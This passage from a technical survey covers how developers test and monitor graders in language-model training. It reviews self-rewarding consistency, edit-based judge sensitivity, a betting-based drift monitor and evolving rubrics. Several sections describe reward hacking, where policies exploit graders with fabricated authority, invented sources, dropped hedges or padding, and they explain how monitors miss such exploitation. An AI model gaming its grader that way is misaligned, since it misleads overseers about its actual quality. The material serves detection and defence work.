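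Wang and colleagues also measured ranking accuracy after each round, on self-generated pairs with known labels and on RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs. The *CREAM* graders were consistently more accurate than the standard ones, but their accuracy never exceeded about 70%. Their higher consistency is probably due in part to the softened labels, which limit how far one round can move the model. The less a model changes, the more closely its rankings will match its predecessor's.

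In a longer run of five self-rewarding rounds, the method prevented a collapse. The standard model's benchmark average had fallen to 68.6% by the end, while the *CREAM* model's was 82.7%. However, small changes in consistency did not track quality. Between the third and fourth rounds, the consistency rate rose from 0.87 to 0.89 while the benchmark average fell from 83.7% to 83.1%. The paper also reports the rate for the first *CREAM* comparison as 0.73 in its main results but 0.39 in an appendix. The discrepancy matters because a rate below 0.5 would make training favour the answer that the grader ranked worst.

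Measuring the rate worked better than choosing a fixed one by hand, which gave an average of 81.3% at M3. A single average rate gave 83.4%, and a separate rate for each prompt gave 82.2%. Consistency therefore seems more useful for deciding how much to trust a whole round of labels than for finding individual bad ones. The tau for a single prompt is noisy because five answers provide only ten pairs.

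### Two graders inside one model

A self-rewarding model can score answers by the log-probability method above or by acting as an LLM judge, and the two methods can also disagree within a round. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared them on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In each of three rounds, the methods disagreed on 48–52% of pairs, about the rate expected if one of them had chosen at random.

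On pairs from the previous round's training data, the log-probability scores nearly reproduce the labels that the previous model assigned, so the disagreement there is mainly between the current judge and the previous one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that either the judge has improved and now contradicts bad labels from the previous round, or it has failed to improve and its new labels are bad.

The judge's accuracy on labelled pairs favours the second explanation. On RewardBench, it chose correctly about 50% of the time, or 60% when the researchers started from a more capable version of Mistral. A judge that guesses will disagree with any other grader about half the time, however good that grader is.

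The researchers then trained the two graders to agree and kept only the pairs on which they agreed as preference data. A separate term in the loss rewarded confident predictions, because two graders that give each answer in every pair a 50% chance of being better also agree perfectly. After three rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length, had risen from 10.8% to 24.9%. With standard self-rewarding, it stayed at about 10.7%. In the last round, leaving out either the agreement training or the filter lowered the win rate by a little over 2 percentage points.

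### Three explanations for low agreement

After a designed revision, a low tau between the old and new graders can reflect noise among near-equal answers, grader degradation or the intended change of criterion. To distinguish them, developers have to look at which pairs swapped. In this invented example, 20 of 100 pairs swap in each case, so tau is always 0.6:

| Explanation | Clear-cut pairs that swap (of 40) | Near-ties that swap (of 40) | Pairs meant to reverse that swap (of 20) |
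|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Degradation | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Intended change | 0 | 2 | 18 |

Near-ties need separate treatment because other graders, like the Llama 2 reward model, are less reliable on them. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that both reward models and LLM judges agree less with human ratings on such answers. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested a small Gemma judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments with human quality scores. When the judge gave the same verdict in both presentation orders, it agreed with people 55% of the time if the human scores were close and 93% if they were far apart.

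Repeat runs also help, because noise swaps different pairs each time. A reward model always gives the same answer the same score, so its developers would need to train it twice on the same data and compare the results. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) comes close to this with ten reward models trained on identical data. The variance of their scores for a single answer averaged more than 4 for four groups of RewardBench pairs. But offsets between the models, which don't change how each model ranks answers, could account for much of that variance. The rank agreement among the ten would be a better baseline.

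Mild degradation is the hardest case because it can affect close pairs while leaving clear-cut ones intact. The Gemma judge shows how easily developers could miss it. This judge was also the policy being trained to write better arguments about moral dilemmas, so it changed with every training step. Its accuracy hardly changed (82.4% before training and 82.2% after) on the 6,433 pairs it could decide both times. But the share of pairs it could not decide, because it called a tie or changed its verdict with the presentation order, rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. An accuracy figure excluding undecided pairs would have hidden this loss of discriminative power.

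### High agreement and shared errors

Agreement between two graders limits how much their accuracies can differ, but it doesn't show how accurate either one is. If two graders order 92% of a set of pairs the same way, their accuracies on that set differ by at most 8 percentage points, but both could be right 90% of the time or 55% of the time.

The *CREAM* results show how large the overlap in errors could be. If M2 and M3 agreed on 92% of a set of pairs and M3 was right on 70% of that whole set, both would be wrong on at least 22% of it. This is only an illustration, because the published agreement and accuracy figures come from different sets of pairs.

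Agreement is better evidence when graders make their mistakes independently. If one grader is right 60% of the time, another 70%, and their errors are unrelated, they are right on 78% of the pairs they agree about. If they make the same mistakes, the gain disappears. Zhou and colleagues found that pairs on which both internal graders agreed had more accurate labels, but without agreement training, that accuracy gradually declined from round to round in the more capable model.

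Successive graders are especially likely to share errors, because each learns from its predecessor's labels or starts from its weights. Wang and colleagues replaced the previous round's grader with a separately trained reward model. This raised the weaker Llama-2 model's benchmark average after one round from 48.8% to 50.2%, but made almost no difference for Llama-3.

Consistency also becomes less useful as a check once it is a training target. *ConsistRM* (2026) rewards an LLM judge for consistent verdicts and critiques, without using human labels. The judge did well on labelled benchmarks, but its consistency alone would not have shown that it was accurate.

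### Edits that should and should not change a verdict

Editing an answer in a known way gives a more direct test than comparing two graders' rankings. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, published in August 2026, Chen and colleagues score judges separately on their two requirements for a valid judge:

- Invariance, S, is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same.
- Sensitivity, R, is the share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes.

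A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless, but each has an average score of 0.5 across S and R. The paper proves that every combination of S and R is possible, so a high S implies nothing about R. A high R is equally uninformative without S, because the judge may be changing its verdict after every edit.

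The researchers tested whether judges notice when a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Some meaningful edits widened a claim's scope, for example by changing "some" to "all". Others made the claim stronger, for example by deleting "may". Harmless edits changed the formatting, clause order or formality. Models from three families wrote the edits, checked them and acted as judges, so no family assessed its own work.

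Three annotators independently judged whether the edit had changed the claim in each of 478 sentence pairs, without knowing which sentence was the original. Any two of them agreed on 85% of pairs on average. The researchers kept 246 of 288 meaningful edits and 96 of 190 harmless ones. They dropped two types of harmless edit that add words, because the annotators could not agree whether these left the claim unchanged. The S scores therefore do not cover padding, one of the best-known ways to mislead a grader.

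Judges differ in how readily they change a verdict, so their raw sensitivities are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a graded score and set a cut-off at which S was at least 0.90. At those cut-offs, the seven judges had an average S of 0.945 and an average R of only 0.319. Sensitivity ranged from 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout. Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better.

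| Edit | Effect on the claim | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier | Wider scope | 44.5% |
| Extend to a neighbouring field | Wider scope | 44.5% |
| Restate one observation as a general fact | Wider scope | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Wider scope | 29.9% |
| Remove a condition | Stronger | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier | Stronger | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Stronger | 21.0% |
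| Reorder clauses | None | 8.4% |
| Make the wording more formal | None | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | None | 2.9% |

On average, the judges detected 38% of edits that widened scope and 26% of those that made a claim stronger. All seven judges detected scope edits more often, and the 95% interval for the average gap runs from 5 to 19 percentage points. In training, such judges would often fail to penalize a policy that learned to drop its hedges, even if their verdicts looked very stable.

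Two of the paper's other claims still lack data. The abstract says that the two types of overclaiming respond in opposite ways when a model is told to be accurate, but the researchers did not run that experiment. They also did not test their prediction that combining several judges would raise S without raising R.

The study also found weaknesses in public sets of labelled pairs. Predictors that used only surface features such as length and punctuation matched 62% of RewardBench's labels after being fitted to other pairs from the same set. Always choosing the shorter answer matched 60%. The self-rewarding judges that scored 50–60% on RewardBench therefore did no better than this length rule, and the 70% ceiling in *CREAM* is only modestly higher.

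### Testing a revision with edited answers

Edited pairs could show whether a revision changed the intended property and left the rest of the grader alone. Developers would score each original and its edited version with both graders, then compare the results for each type of edit. Suppose again that a revised rubric rewards citing sources. These are invented results:

| Edit to the answer | Desired response | Old grader | New grader |
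|---|---|---|---|
| Add a real, relevant source | Score rises | 8% | 85% |
| Add an invented source | Score does not rise | 94% | 42% |
| Insert a factual error | Score falls | 78% | 55% |
| Change the formatting | Score stays about the same | 95% | 95% |

The new grader rewards real sources as intended, but it also rewards most invented ones and detects factual errors less often than before. Developers who looked only at the first and last rows would have accepted the revision.

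The comparison should require the score to move in the right direction. The definition of R counts any change of verdict, so a grader that raised its score after an edit introduced a factual error would still count as sensitive. Reward models also need an adjustment, because almost any edit moves a continuous score slightly. Developers can set a margin for each grader that contains 95% of the score changes from harmless edits, and count only larger changes as responses. Both graders then have the same invariance, so their sensitivities can be compared.

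Writing the edits is the difficult part. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) states that a language model can only approximate an edit that changes only one attribute. *DynaCF* (2026) automatically rejects edits that keep too little of the original wording and, for mathematics and code, edits that drop any of the original numbers. These checks catch careless rewrites, but wording overlap can't show whether an edit is harmless, because changing one word can reverse a claim.

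Using a model to approve the edits can bias the test. An early version of Chen and colleagues' pipeline kept a meaningful edit only if a checking model judged that the claim had become stronger. In one batch, the checking model rejected all 12 edits that strengthened a claim. It identified each change but classified it as unimportant. A test set filtered this way contains only changes that models already recognize as meaningful, which would make every judge look more sensitive than it is.

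No published study appears to have used edited pairs to compare a grader before and after a revision during training. *Causal Rubrics* and *DynaCF* use edits to train reward models, and *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses them to explain what a fixed reward model rewards. The closest experiment is in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), where a small model earns reward when a larger model mistakes the small model's answers for its own. The researchers took correct answers that the small model had written during training and added a minor error, a harmless prefix or both. Errors affected the reward much more than the prefix did. These edits tested the larger model on the kind of text it had to score, but that model stayed frozen, so the experiment did not compare a grader before and after a revision.

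## Experiments on monitoring a stream of scores

Developers usually run a compatibility test or a set of edited answers just before they replace a grader, but an LLM judge hosted by another company can also change without warning in the middle of a run. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a judge whose behaviour changed twice while it checked 31,980 citations. Among citations that were especially likely to be genuine, the share it confirmed as real fell from 66% to 55% at the first change. The judge's records had no timestamps, so only the order of the output file showed when the changes happened.

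Developers have to test the judge repeatedly to catch such a change early, but ordinary statistical tests become unreliable when repeated.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

If nothing has changed, a single test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Each further test on the growing data adds another chance of a false alarm. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts how McPherson explained this to doctors. Ten such tests raise the false alarm rate to nearly 20%, and testing at the 1.07% level each time brings it back to 5%. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), 100 tests at the 5% level gave false alarms in 37.6% of studies.

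If there is no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm is certain eventually. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) derives this from a theorem about random walks, but adds that reaching a strict threshold by chance could take billions of years. That estimate applies to tests that use all the data so far. Many dashboards test only the most recent scores, so each new window of scores is another chance for a false alarm. If the windows are independent, 27 tests at the 5% level give a 75% chance of at least one false alarm.

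### How Li's monitor works

The limit on false alarms in Li's sequential test holds however often anyone looks. The test runs alongside a product that produces a stream of answers, with all scores between 0 and 1. In the main configuration, the whole monitor works like this:

1. A cheap judge scores every new answer, and an expensive judge scores a random 30% of them. The main monitor combines both and tracks each criterion separately for each topic. It raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that an average has fallen more than 0.05 below its healthy level.
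2. After every five new answers, the expensive judge rescores one answer drawn at random from 200 anchors with fixed human labels.
3. The monitor calculates the gap between judge and human, rescaled to run from 0 to 1: g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2.
4. A betting process compares each gap with a baseline q, the original judge's average gap over all the anchors.
5. A rule compares the timing of the main alarm and the anchor alarm, and returns "none", "system" (the product changed) or "judge".

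The betting process comes from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the judge has become harsher. Before each anchor score arrives, the gambler chooses a stake λ based on the earlier gaps. The score then changes the wealth:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(q − g))

A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient, with q and g swapped. If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so neither gambler can expect to gain. According to *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026), the stakes can't depend on the score about to arrive, and they must be small enough that a gambler's wealth never becomes negative.

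In this invented example, the original judge scored the anchors 0.10 above the human labels on average, so q is 0.55. For simplicity, the stake is always 1.

| Judge's score | Human label | g | Wealth if betting on "harsher" | Wealth if betting on "more lenient" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1 × 1.175 = 1.18 | 1 × 0.825 = 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.500 | 1.18 × 1.050 = 1.23 | 0.83 × 0.950 = 0.78 |
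| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 1.23 × 0.925 = 1.14 | 0.78 × 1.075 = 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.250 | 1.14 × 1.300 = 1.48 | 0.84 × 0.700 = 0.59 |

A gambler who starts with 1 in a fair game has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, however long the game lasts. Li accepts a 10% risk of a false anchor alarm and splits it equally among ten bets, one in each direction for each of five criteria. Each bet has a 1% risk, so the alarm sounds when the wealth from any bet reaches 100. With four criteria there are eight bets, so the threshold is 80.

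Small changes take much longer to detect. Suppose the rescaled gaps have a standard deviation of 0.125 and the gambler chooses good stakes from the start. By a rough calculation, a fall of 0.15 in the judge's average score then takes about 40 anchor scores to detect, and a rise of 0.07 takes about 120.

The final rule has to allow for a judge change setting off both alarms, because the main monitor relies on the same judge. Li therefore adds a guard window of W answers:

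- The verdict is "none" if neither alarm sounds.
- It is "judge" if the anchor alarm sounds alone, before the main alarm, or no more than W answers after it.
- It is "system" if the main alarm sounds and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within W answers.

If the main alarm sounds at answer 700 and the anchor alarm at answer 900, a window of 300 gives "judge" and a window of 50 gives "system". When the product and the judge both change, the intended verdict is also "judge", since the main monitor can't be trusted until someone checks the judge. A real decline in the product may go unreported until then.

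### What the monitor detected

Li tested the method on two datasets: HelpSteer2, a public set of chatbot answers with human ratings on five criteria, and TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries with ratings on four. Each test used 1,498 items. Li scored them once, then replayed the stored scores as streams of 1,200 answers, with any change beginning at answer 300. Li ran each condition with 60 random seeds.

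The expensive judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one real change, Li replaced it with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Li calls a version bump, although it is also a smaller model. Average scores changed by −0.008 to +0.072, depending on the criterion. In the other, Li kept the original model but instructed it to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. This changed the averages by −0.152 to +0.025 on HelpSteer2 and by −0.230 to −0.097 on TL;DR. Li also tested an artificial drop of 0.25 with added noise.

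Detecting the version change required a large anchor budget:

| Anchors | Share of positions with an anchor | Detected on HelpSteer2 | Detected on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 20 | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | 1 in 8 | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | 1 in 5 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

The sampling rate probably matters more than the number of anchors. After the change, the three rates yield about 45, 112 and 180 anchor scores, and the rough calculation above suggests that detecting a shift of this size requires about 120. When Li kept 200 anchors and varied only the rate, the median delay in detecting the stricter prompt on HelpSteer2 fell from 830 answers at a rate of 1 in 20 to 430 at 1 in 5.

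None of the runs in which only the version changed ended with the verdict "system", which Li acknowledges is partly a result of the design. The main monitor alarms only when scores fall, and the new version raised them on nearly every criterion, so it could hardly set off that alarm. A lenient judge can also hide a decline. If the product's true average falls by 0.10 and the judge adds 0.07, the measured fall of 0.03 is within the main monitor's tolerance.

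Changes that lower scores are a harder test of whether the monitor identifies the right component. In 60 HelpSteer2 runs with the artificial drop, only the judge had changed. With 200 anchors at a rate of 1 in 5 and a guard window of 50, the verdict was correctly "judge" in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors at a rate of 1 in 20, it was wrongly "system" in 48 of the 60, and in 58 of 60 runs on TL;DR. The main monitor had reacted to the changed judge about 300 answers before the anchors did.

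Making the main monitor more sensitive can therefore make the verdicts worse. Under the stricter prompt on HelpSteer2, with the anchor rate fixed at 1 in 5, the share of wrong "system" verdicts rose from 3% with the least sensitive main monitor to 33% with the most sensitive one.

A wider guard window gives the anchors more time. The next table shows the number of wrong "system" verdicts under the stricter prompt, out of 120 runs per dataset. The product also got worse in half of the runs.

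| Guard window (answers) | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 | 5 |
| 150 | 18 | 1 |
| 300 | 10 | 0 |

Results were better on TL;DR because the prompt lowered scores more there, so the anchor alarm came after a median of 205 answers, compared with 370 on HelpSteer2. Li describes the TL;DR result as 240 correct runs out of 240, but the published counts add up to 120. Widening the window changed no verdicts in the runs with an unchanged judge. Its main drawback is that the team waits longer before it can blame the product.

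The monitor was less reliable at detecting real declines in the product. With the judge unchanged, it returned "system" in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. In most of the other runs, it returned "none".

The main configuration costs about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every answer, or about $1.20 instead of $1.87 for 1,200 answers at Li's prices. These figures leave out the human labels for the anchors, which would probably cost far more. A configuration that costs 21% as much as having the expensive judge score everything misses most declines in the product.

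The 60 seeds show how results vary with the order and choice of answers. Li tested only two real judge changes, both with Gemini models, so it's unclear from these results how well the method would work on other changes.

### Comparison with simpler tests

Li also ran two older methods on the same anchor scores. The first was a rolling z-test, repeated after every anchor score, which checks whether the average gap in a recent window differs from the baseline at the 5% level. The second was Page-Hinkley, a method from 1954 that adds up deviations from the baseline and raises an alarm when the total has moved far enough. Li used 60 separate streams without a change to set the Page-Hinkley threshold, allowing false alarms in 10% of streams.

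| | Rolling z-test | Page-Hinkley | Betting process |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, HelpSteer2 | 75% | 8% | 3% |
| False alarms, TL;DR | 67% | 3% | 3% |
| Version change detected, HelpSteer2 | 73% | 8% | 97% |
| Version change detected, TL;DR | 83% | 40% | 83% |
| Stricter prompt detected, HelpSteer2 | 73% | 65% | 97% |
| Stricter prompt detected, TL;DR | 83% | 100% | 100% |

The z-test missed changes mainly because it had already raised a false alarm, as it did before the change in 16 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2. Early alarms probably also explain why the betting process scores 97% here rather than the 60 of 60 reported earlier for the version change.

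An uncorrected z-test is a weak baseline, since a stricter significance level at each check would remove many of its false alarms. Page-Hinkley is a fairer comparison. It matched the betting process on the stricter TL;DR prompt, though it was slower, and it did much worse on the smaller version change.

A test that stays valid however often the results are checked is less sensitive than a single planned test. In the simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a betting test had detected a real effect in 21% of studies by the time each group had 200 participants. A single test planned for that size detects it 52% of the time. Developers who announce a revision know when to look, so one planned comparison on the anchors is the better tool then. The betting test is useful between revisions.

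### From a product to a policy in training

Li monitored evaluation streams in which the answers came from stored datasets and no policy was learning from the judge's scores. In a reinforcement learning run, the policy takes the place of the product and changes at every step.

The anchor test carries over easily to training because the policy can't affect the anchors. A delay of 370 answers would be less than two steps in Agnihotri and Kapoor's run, which had 100 steps of 256 answers each. Training could also use a much lower anchor rate than Li used. One anchor per 100 answers would add only 1% to the number of judge calls, but a shift as small as the version change would then take nearly half the run to detect.

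A statistical test for unannounced changes is unnecessary for some graders. A frozen reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so one anchor score that differs by more than rounding error proves that something changed. The online reward model that Asghari and colleagues studied changes after every batch, so testing whether it has changed is pointless.

The gambler also responds more slowly to changes that come late in a long run. In Li's experiments, the change came after about 60 anchor scores. The stake depends on the average of all earlier gaps, so after thousands of uneventful scores it will adjust slowly, and the wealth may also have shrunk by then. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve a general form of this problem by starting a new betting process at every step and combining them. Their method guarantees a minimum average time before a false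 alarm, such as 1,000 observations, instead of limiting the chance of ever having one.

### Resetting the baseline after an announced revision

A deliberate revision of the grader will set off the anchor alarm if it moves the average score far enough. The alarm then gives developers no new information, and developers following the guard rule will attribute any decline in the policy at that time to the judge. After the revision, developers need to score every anchor with the new grader, calculate a new baseline and restart the betting at a wealth of 1. They also need to set new healthy levels for the main monitor.

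Each restart adds its own risk of a false alarm. A run with five revisions has six monitoring periods, and if each has a 10% risk, the total could reach 60%. Keeping the total at 10% requires raising the threshold from 100 to 600, which takes roughly 40% more anchor scores to reach.

Resetting the baseline too readily is dangerous because whatever the revised grader does then counts as normal. If the revision damaged the grader, the alarm won't go off as long as the damage stays the same. The baseline should therefore be reset only after the new grader has passed a comparison with the old one.

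Hospitals face a similar decision with control charts, which mark the range in which a measurement normally varies. NHS England's *Making data count* (2019) advises recalculating that range only after a clear shift that has a known cause and has lasted for enough readings. The guide uses dice rolls to show the risks of recalculating too soon and of never recalculating. An analyst who recalculated after four readings got three false signals from dice that hadn't changed. Another never recalculated and missed a later fall because the results were still well above the original range. Developers can rescore all the anchors at once instead of waiting for new readings as hospitals must.

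An LLM judge's scores vary from run to run, however, so a single pass over the anchors gives only an approximate baseline. Li avoided this by replaying stored scores. A live betting process keeps accumulating evidence, so even a tiny error in the baseline will eventually cause a false alarm. Averaging several passes reduces the error, and a tolerance like the main monitor's 0.05 would cover the rest.

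If the revision changed a criterion, people should relabel the affected anchors before developers calculate the new baseline. Changing the labels later would shift the gaps and could set off the alarm.

As long as the human labels stay fixed, any change in the average gap depends only on the change in the judge's average score. The alarm therefore sounds whether the judge has moved towards the labels or away from them. Subtracting the labels mostly reduces noise, by removing differences in quality between the anchors. Outdated labels wouldn't stop the test from detecting a later unannounced change, but they would make the gap a misleading measure of accuracy.

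### Changes that leave the average in place

A test of the average gap can miss a change in how the grader orders answers. In Zhang and Yang's experiments, for instance, the Gemma upgrade reordered many proposals but barely moved the average score of ordinary ones. Similarly, in Li's version change, the average score on HelpSteer2's correctness criterion moved by only 0.008, but 30% of individual scores changed. Some of those changes may be noise, since Li doesn't report how often the old judge repeated its own scores.

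The test can also miss a grader that stops distinguishing between anchors. If the grader starts giving every anchor the old average score, the average gap stays exactly at the baseline.

The same betting method could monitor discriminative power directly, although Li didn't try this. Developers would bet on whether the grader orders labelled anchor pairs correctly. Suppose it normally gets 90% right and they want an alarm if its accuracy falls below 85%. With a stake of 1, each pair in the right order multiplies the wealth by 0.85 and each pair in the wrong order multiplies it by 1.85. If accuracy falls to 70%, the wealth takes about 33 pairs on average to reach 10, the threshold for a single test with a 10% risk of a false alarm. Ties would count as wrong, so the test would also detect a collapse in resolution. Unlike the test for any change, it would stay useful for a grader that developers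 update continuously.

### Errors on the policy's new answers

A verdict of "none" doesn't show that training is going well. The main monitor detects falling scores, but a policy that exploits its grader raises them. The anchors can't reveal the problem either. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use the term "judge drift" for this case, where an unchanged judge agrees less with people because the answers it scores have changed.

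Better analysis of the training log can't, in general, reveal whether a checker is accepting wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for a fixed automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones. They compare a case where all accepted answers are correct with one where some are wrong. The checker gives the same rewards in both cases, so the training records look the same and any alarm based on them goes off equally often. Only outside information about which answers are correct can distinguish the two cases.

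*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate evaluation during training as outside information, and stops an RLHF job when the evaluation score falls twice in a row. In a simulation, 98% of the jobs it stopped were exploiting their reward model, and it stopped only 1.5% of healthy jobs. The simulated scores made the task fairly easy, because exploiting runs always peaked and then declined, while healthy ones kept rising apart from noise. In a real run, the evaluation would also need its own fixed grader, because with the revised grader a series of stricter rubrics could look like a failing policy.

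Fresh human labels are more direct evidence. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed judge that a team checks every week on about 300 newly labelled items, with extra weight on recent ones. The team accepts the judge if its agreement with the raters falls within the range of their agreement with one another. Raters disagree more on harder items, which widens that range. The wider range keeps the team from blaming the judge for difficult items, but it also makes a real decline on those items harder to detect. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), the team investigates both the judge and the human raters when agreement falls too far, since either could have changed.

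## Training runs in which the grader is revised on purpose

Several training methods published in 2025 and 2026 revise the grader routinely, some at every training step. They do so because fixed rubrics saturate or leave loopholes, and fixed reward models lose accuracy as the policy's answers change. But any revision can damage the grader, and whether developers would notice depends on what they kept fixed while changing it.

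### How a fixed rubric loses resolution

In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how scores shift when the rubric stays the same. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on writing tasks with rubrics written in advance. They then scored answers from before training and from step 120 with both a continuous scorer, which rates each criterion between 0 and 1, and a checklist, which records whether the answer meets each requirement.

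| | Continuous, step 0 | Continuous, step 120 | Checklist, step 0 | Checklist, step 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.645 | 0.785 | 0.878 | 0.945 |
| Standard deviation within a prompt | 0.024 | 0.038 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Prompts whose answers all tie | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% | 53.1% |

A log of average scores would have shown the same upward trend for both graders, but the checklist's spread halved while the continuous scorer's grew somewhat. The percentages fit a sample of only 32 prompts, so the fall in ties for the continuous scorer (from 16 prompts to 11) could be chance. The rise for the checklist (from 6 to 17) is less likely to be chance.

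Answers can score high on a checklist without being good. The same researchers collected 20 answers that used invented authority, such as made-up statistics, to sound expert. The checklist gave them an average of 0.958, and the continuous scorer gave them 0.709. A third scorer, which starts from full marks and deducts for flaws, gave them 0.423. A policy can therefore reach the top checklist score either by learning the task or by learning to look as if it had.

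### Ties at the top of the scale

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, try to sort these ties automatically. In their method, RACE, one 8-billion-parameter model both answers prompts and writes the rubrics for them, and a frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters applies the rubrics. For each group of eight answers, the method does the following:

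1. It checks whether the scores have almost no spread or too many ties. If they have enough spread, the policy learns from the group as usual.
2. If they don't, it measures how varied the answers are, using the share of distinct three-token sequences and the distance between numerical representations of their meaning.
3. If the answers are nearly identical, it attributes the tie to the policy and skips the group.
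4. If the answers vary, it attributes the tie to the rubric. It skips the group but stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as training data for writing better rubrics.

When ties at high scores persist across batches, training switches from answering prompts to writing rubrics. It switches back when the rubrics stop improving.

The fourth step is too quick to treat tied scores as a fault in the rubric, because eight correct solutions can differ in wording and still deserve the same score. Chen and colleagues therefore also checked whether the tied scores were high or low. Of 32,653 groups, 24.5% had zero variance. In 95.5% of those, every answer scored at least 0.8, and in 2.2% every answer scored at most 0.2. They conclude that the rubrics almost never failed by rejecting every answer and that the policy had usually met all the criteria.

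The first conclusion is well supported, but the second needs more evidence. Every answer scored at least 0.8 in 75.4% of all groups in the run, which implies that the same was true of about 69% of the groups with some variance. A lenient judge would produce the same pattern as a successful policy. The small judge was probably part of the problem, because with rubrics from the same generator it reached only 49.2% accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public test of graders, while GPT-5.4, a stronger model, reached 65.7%. Labelling a few dozen of the tied groups would show how many of the ties were deserved.

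Well-formed rubrics don't guarantee informative scores either. In a comparison run that switched between the two kinds of training on a fixed schedule, the share of rubrics in a valid format rose from 70% at step 200 to 82% at step 1,000, but the share of groups with zero variance also rose, from 32% to 44%.

### Revisions that preserve old mistakes

RACE trains its rubric writer on the stored pairs. A new rubric earns

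reward = new gap / max(old gap, 0.05), limited to the range from −1 to 1

where each gap is the score of the answer that the old rubric preferred minus the score of the other. Suppose the old rubric gave answer A 0.85 and answer B 0.80. A new rubric that gives A 0.95 and B 0.75 earns the full reward of 1. One that puts B ahead by 0.05 earns −1.

This rewards a new rubric for separating answers in whichever direction the old rubric leaned. If the old rubric slightly preferred padded answers, a new rubric that strongly prefers them earns the maximum, and one that corrects the mistake earns the minimum. Spread and rank consistency with the old grader would both look normal after a bad revision. The eight benchmarks of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge could expose the harm because they are outside the loop. The trained policy averaged 73.0 on them, against 71.3 for the fixed schedule.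 That supports the method as a whole but not any particular rubric update.

Chen and colleagues also report a case where a grader's test accuracy poorly predicted the performance of the policy trained on it. A conventional reward model scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, far above any of the rubric methods, but the policy trained on it averaged 63.5 on the eight benchmarks, the lowest of the methods compared.

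### Testing a revision before using it

*EvoRS* compares graders during the run. Its grader is a small program that specifies the criteria, how to score each one and how to combine the scores. Every five steps, GPT-5.4 uses recent answers and their scores to identify a weakness and propose several revised graders. The current grader and the candidates then score the same answers to 12 recent prompts: three with low scores, three with high scores, three with widely spread scores and three chosen at random.

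A candidate grader has to run without errors, keep a minimum spread of scores and avoid large losses on several measures of grader health. The system then favours the candidate that best fixes the diagnosed weakness without changing the scores of sound answers. If none qualifies, it keeps the old grader. At step 25 of a writing run, for example, the accepted revision penalised leftover template text and unsupported detail. On 48 replayed answers, it raised the standard deviation of the scores from 0.067 to 0.073.

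The replay compares grader versions on the policy's own recent answers, so it avoids the problem of outdated anchors. It can confirm that a revision lowers the scores of answers that GPT-5.4 has diagnosed as bad, but without human labels it can't confirm that the diagnosis was right.

Li and colleagues cover part of this gap with an audit that was hidden from GPT-5.4 during training. Before comparing methods, they inspected the untrained model's outputs and drew up a list of shortcuts, such as fabricated authority and claims that an answer meets its own requirements. Another model then checked final answers for these shortcuts. On writing tasks, 7.7% of the untrained model's answers contained a shortcut, compared with 13.8% and 14.7% after training with two kinds of fixed rubric and 6.5% after training with *EvoRS*. Running the same audit at intermediate checkpoints could have exposed a harmful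 revision if it encouraged one of the listed shortcuts.

The role-play results are a reason not to use within-prompt variance as a measure of quality. Another method with changing rubrics had more than twice the variance of *EvoRS* (0.0137 against 0.0063), but its policy used shortcuts in 9.6% of its turns, compared with 5.3% for *EvoRS*, and scored about six points lower on the role-play benchmark.

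The researchers also took the final grader from a completed run and used it from the first step of a new run. The resulting policy scored 60.6 on role-play, compared with 65.7 when the grader changed during training and 60.9 for the untrained model. A grader that works late in training may therefore work poorly at the start, which fits Razin and colleagues' proof that a grader's usefulness depends on the policy. The result needs repeating, because chance differences between training runs could explain some of the gap.

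### Validity, variance and agreement

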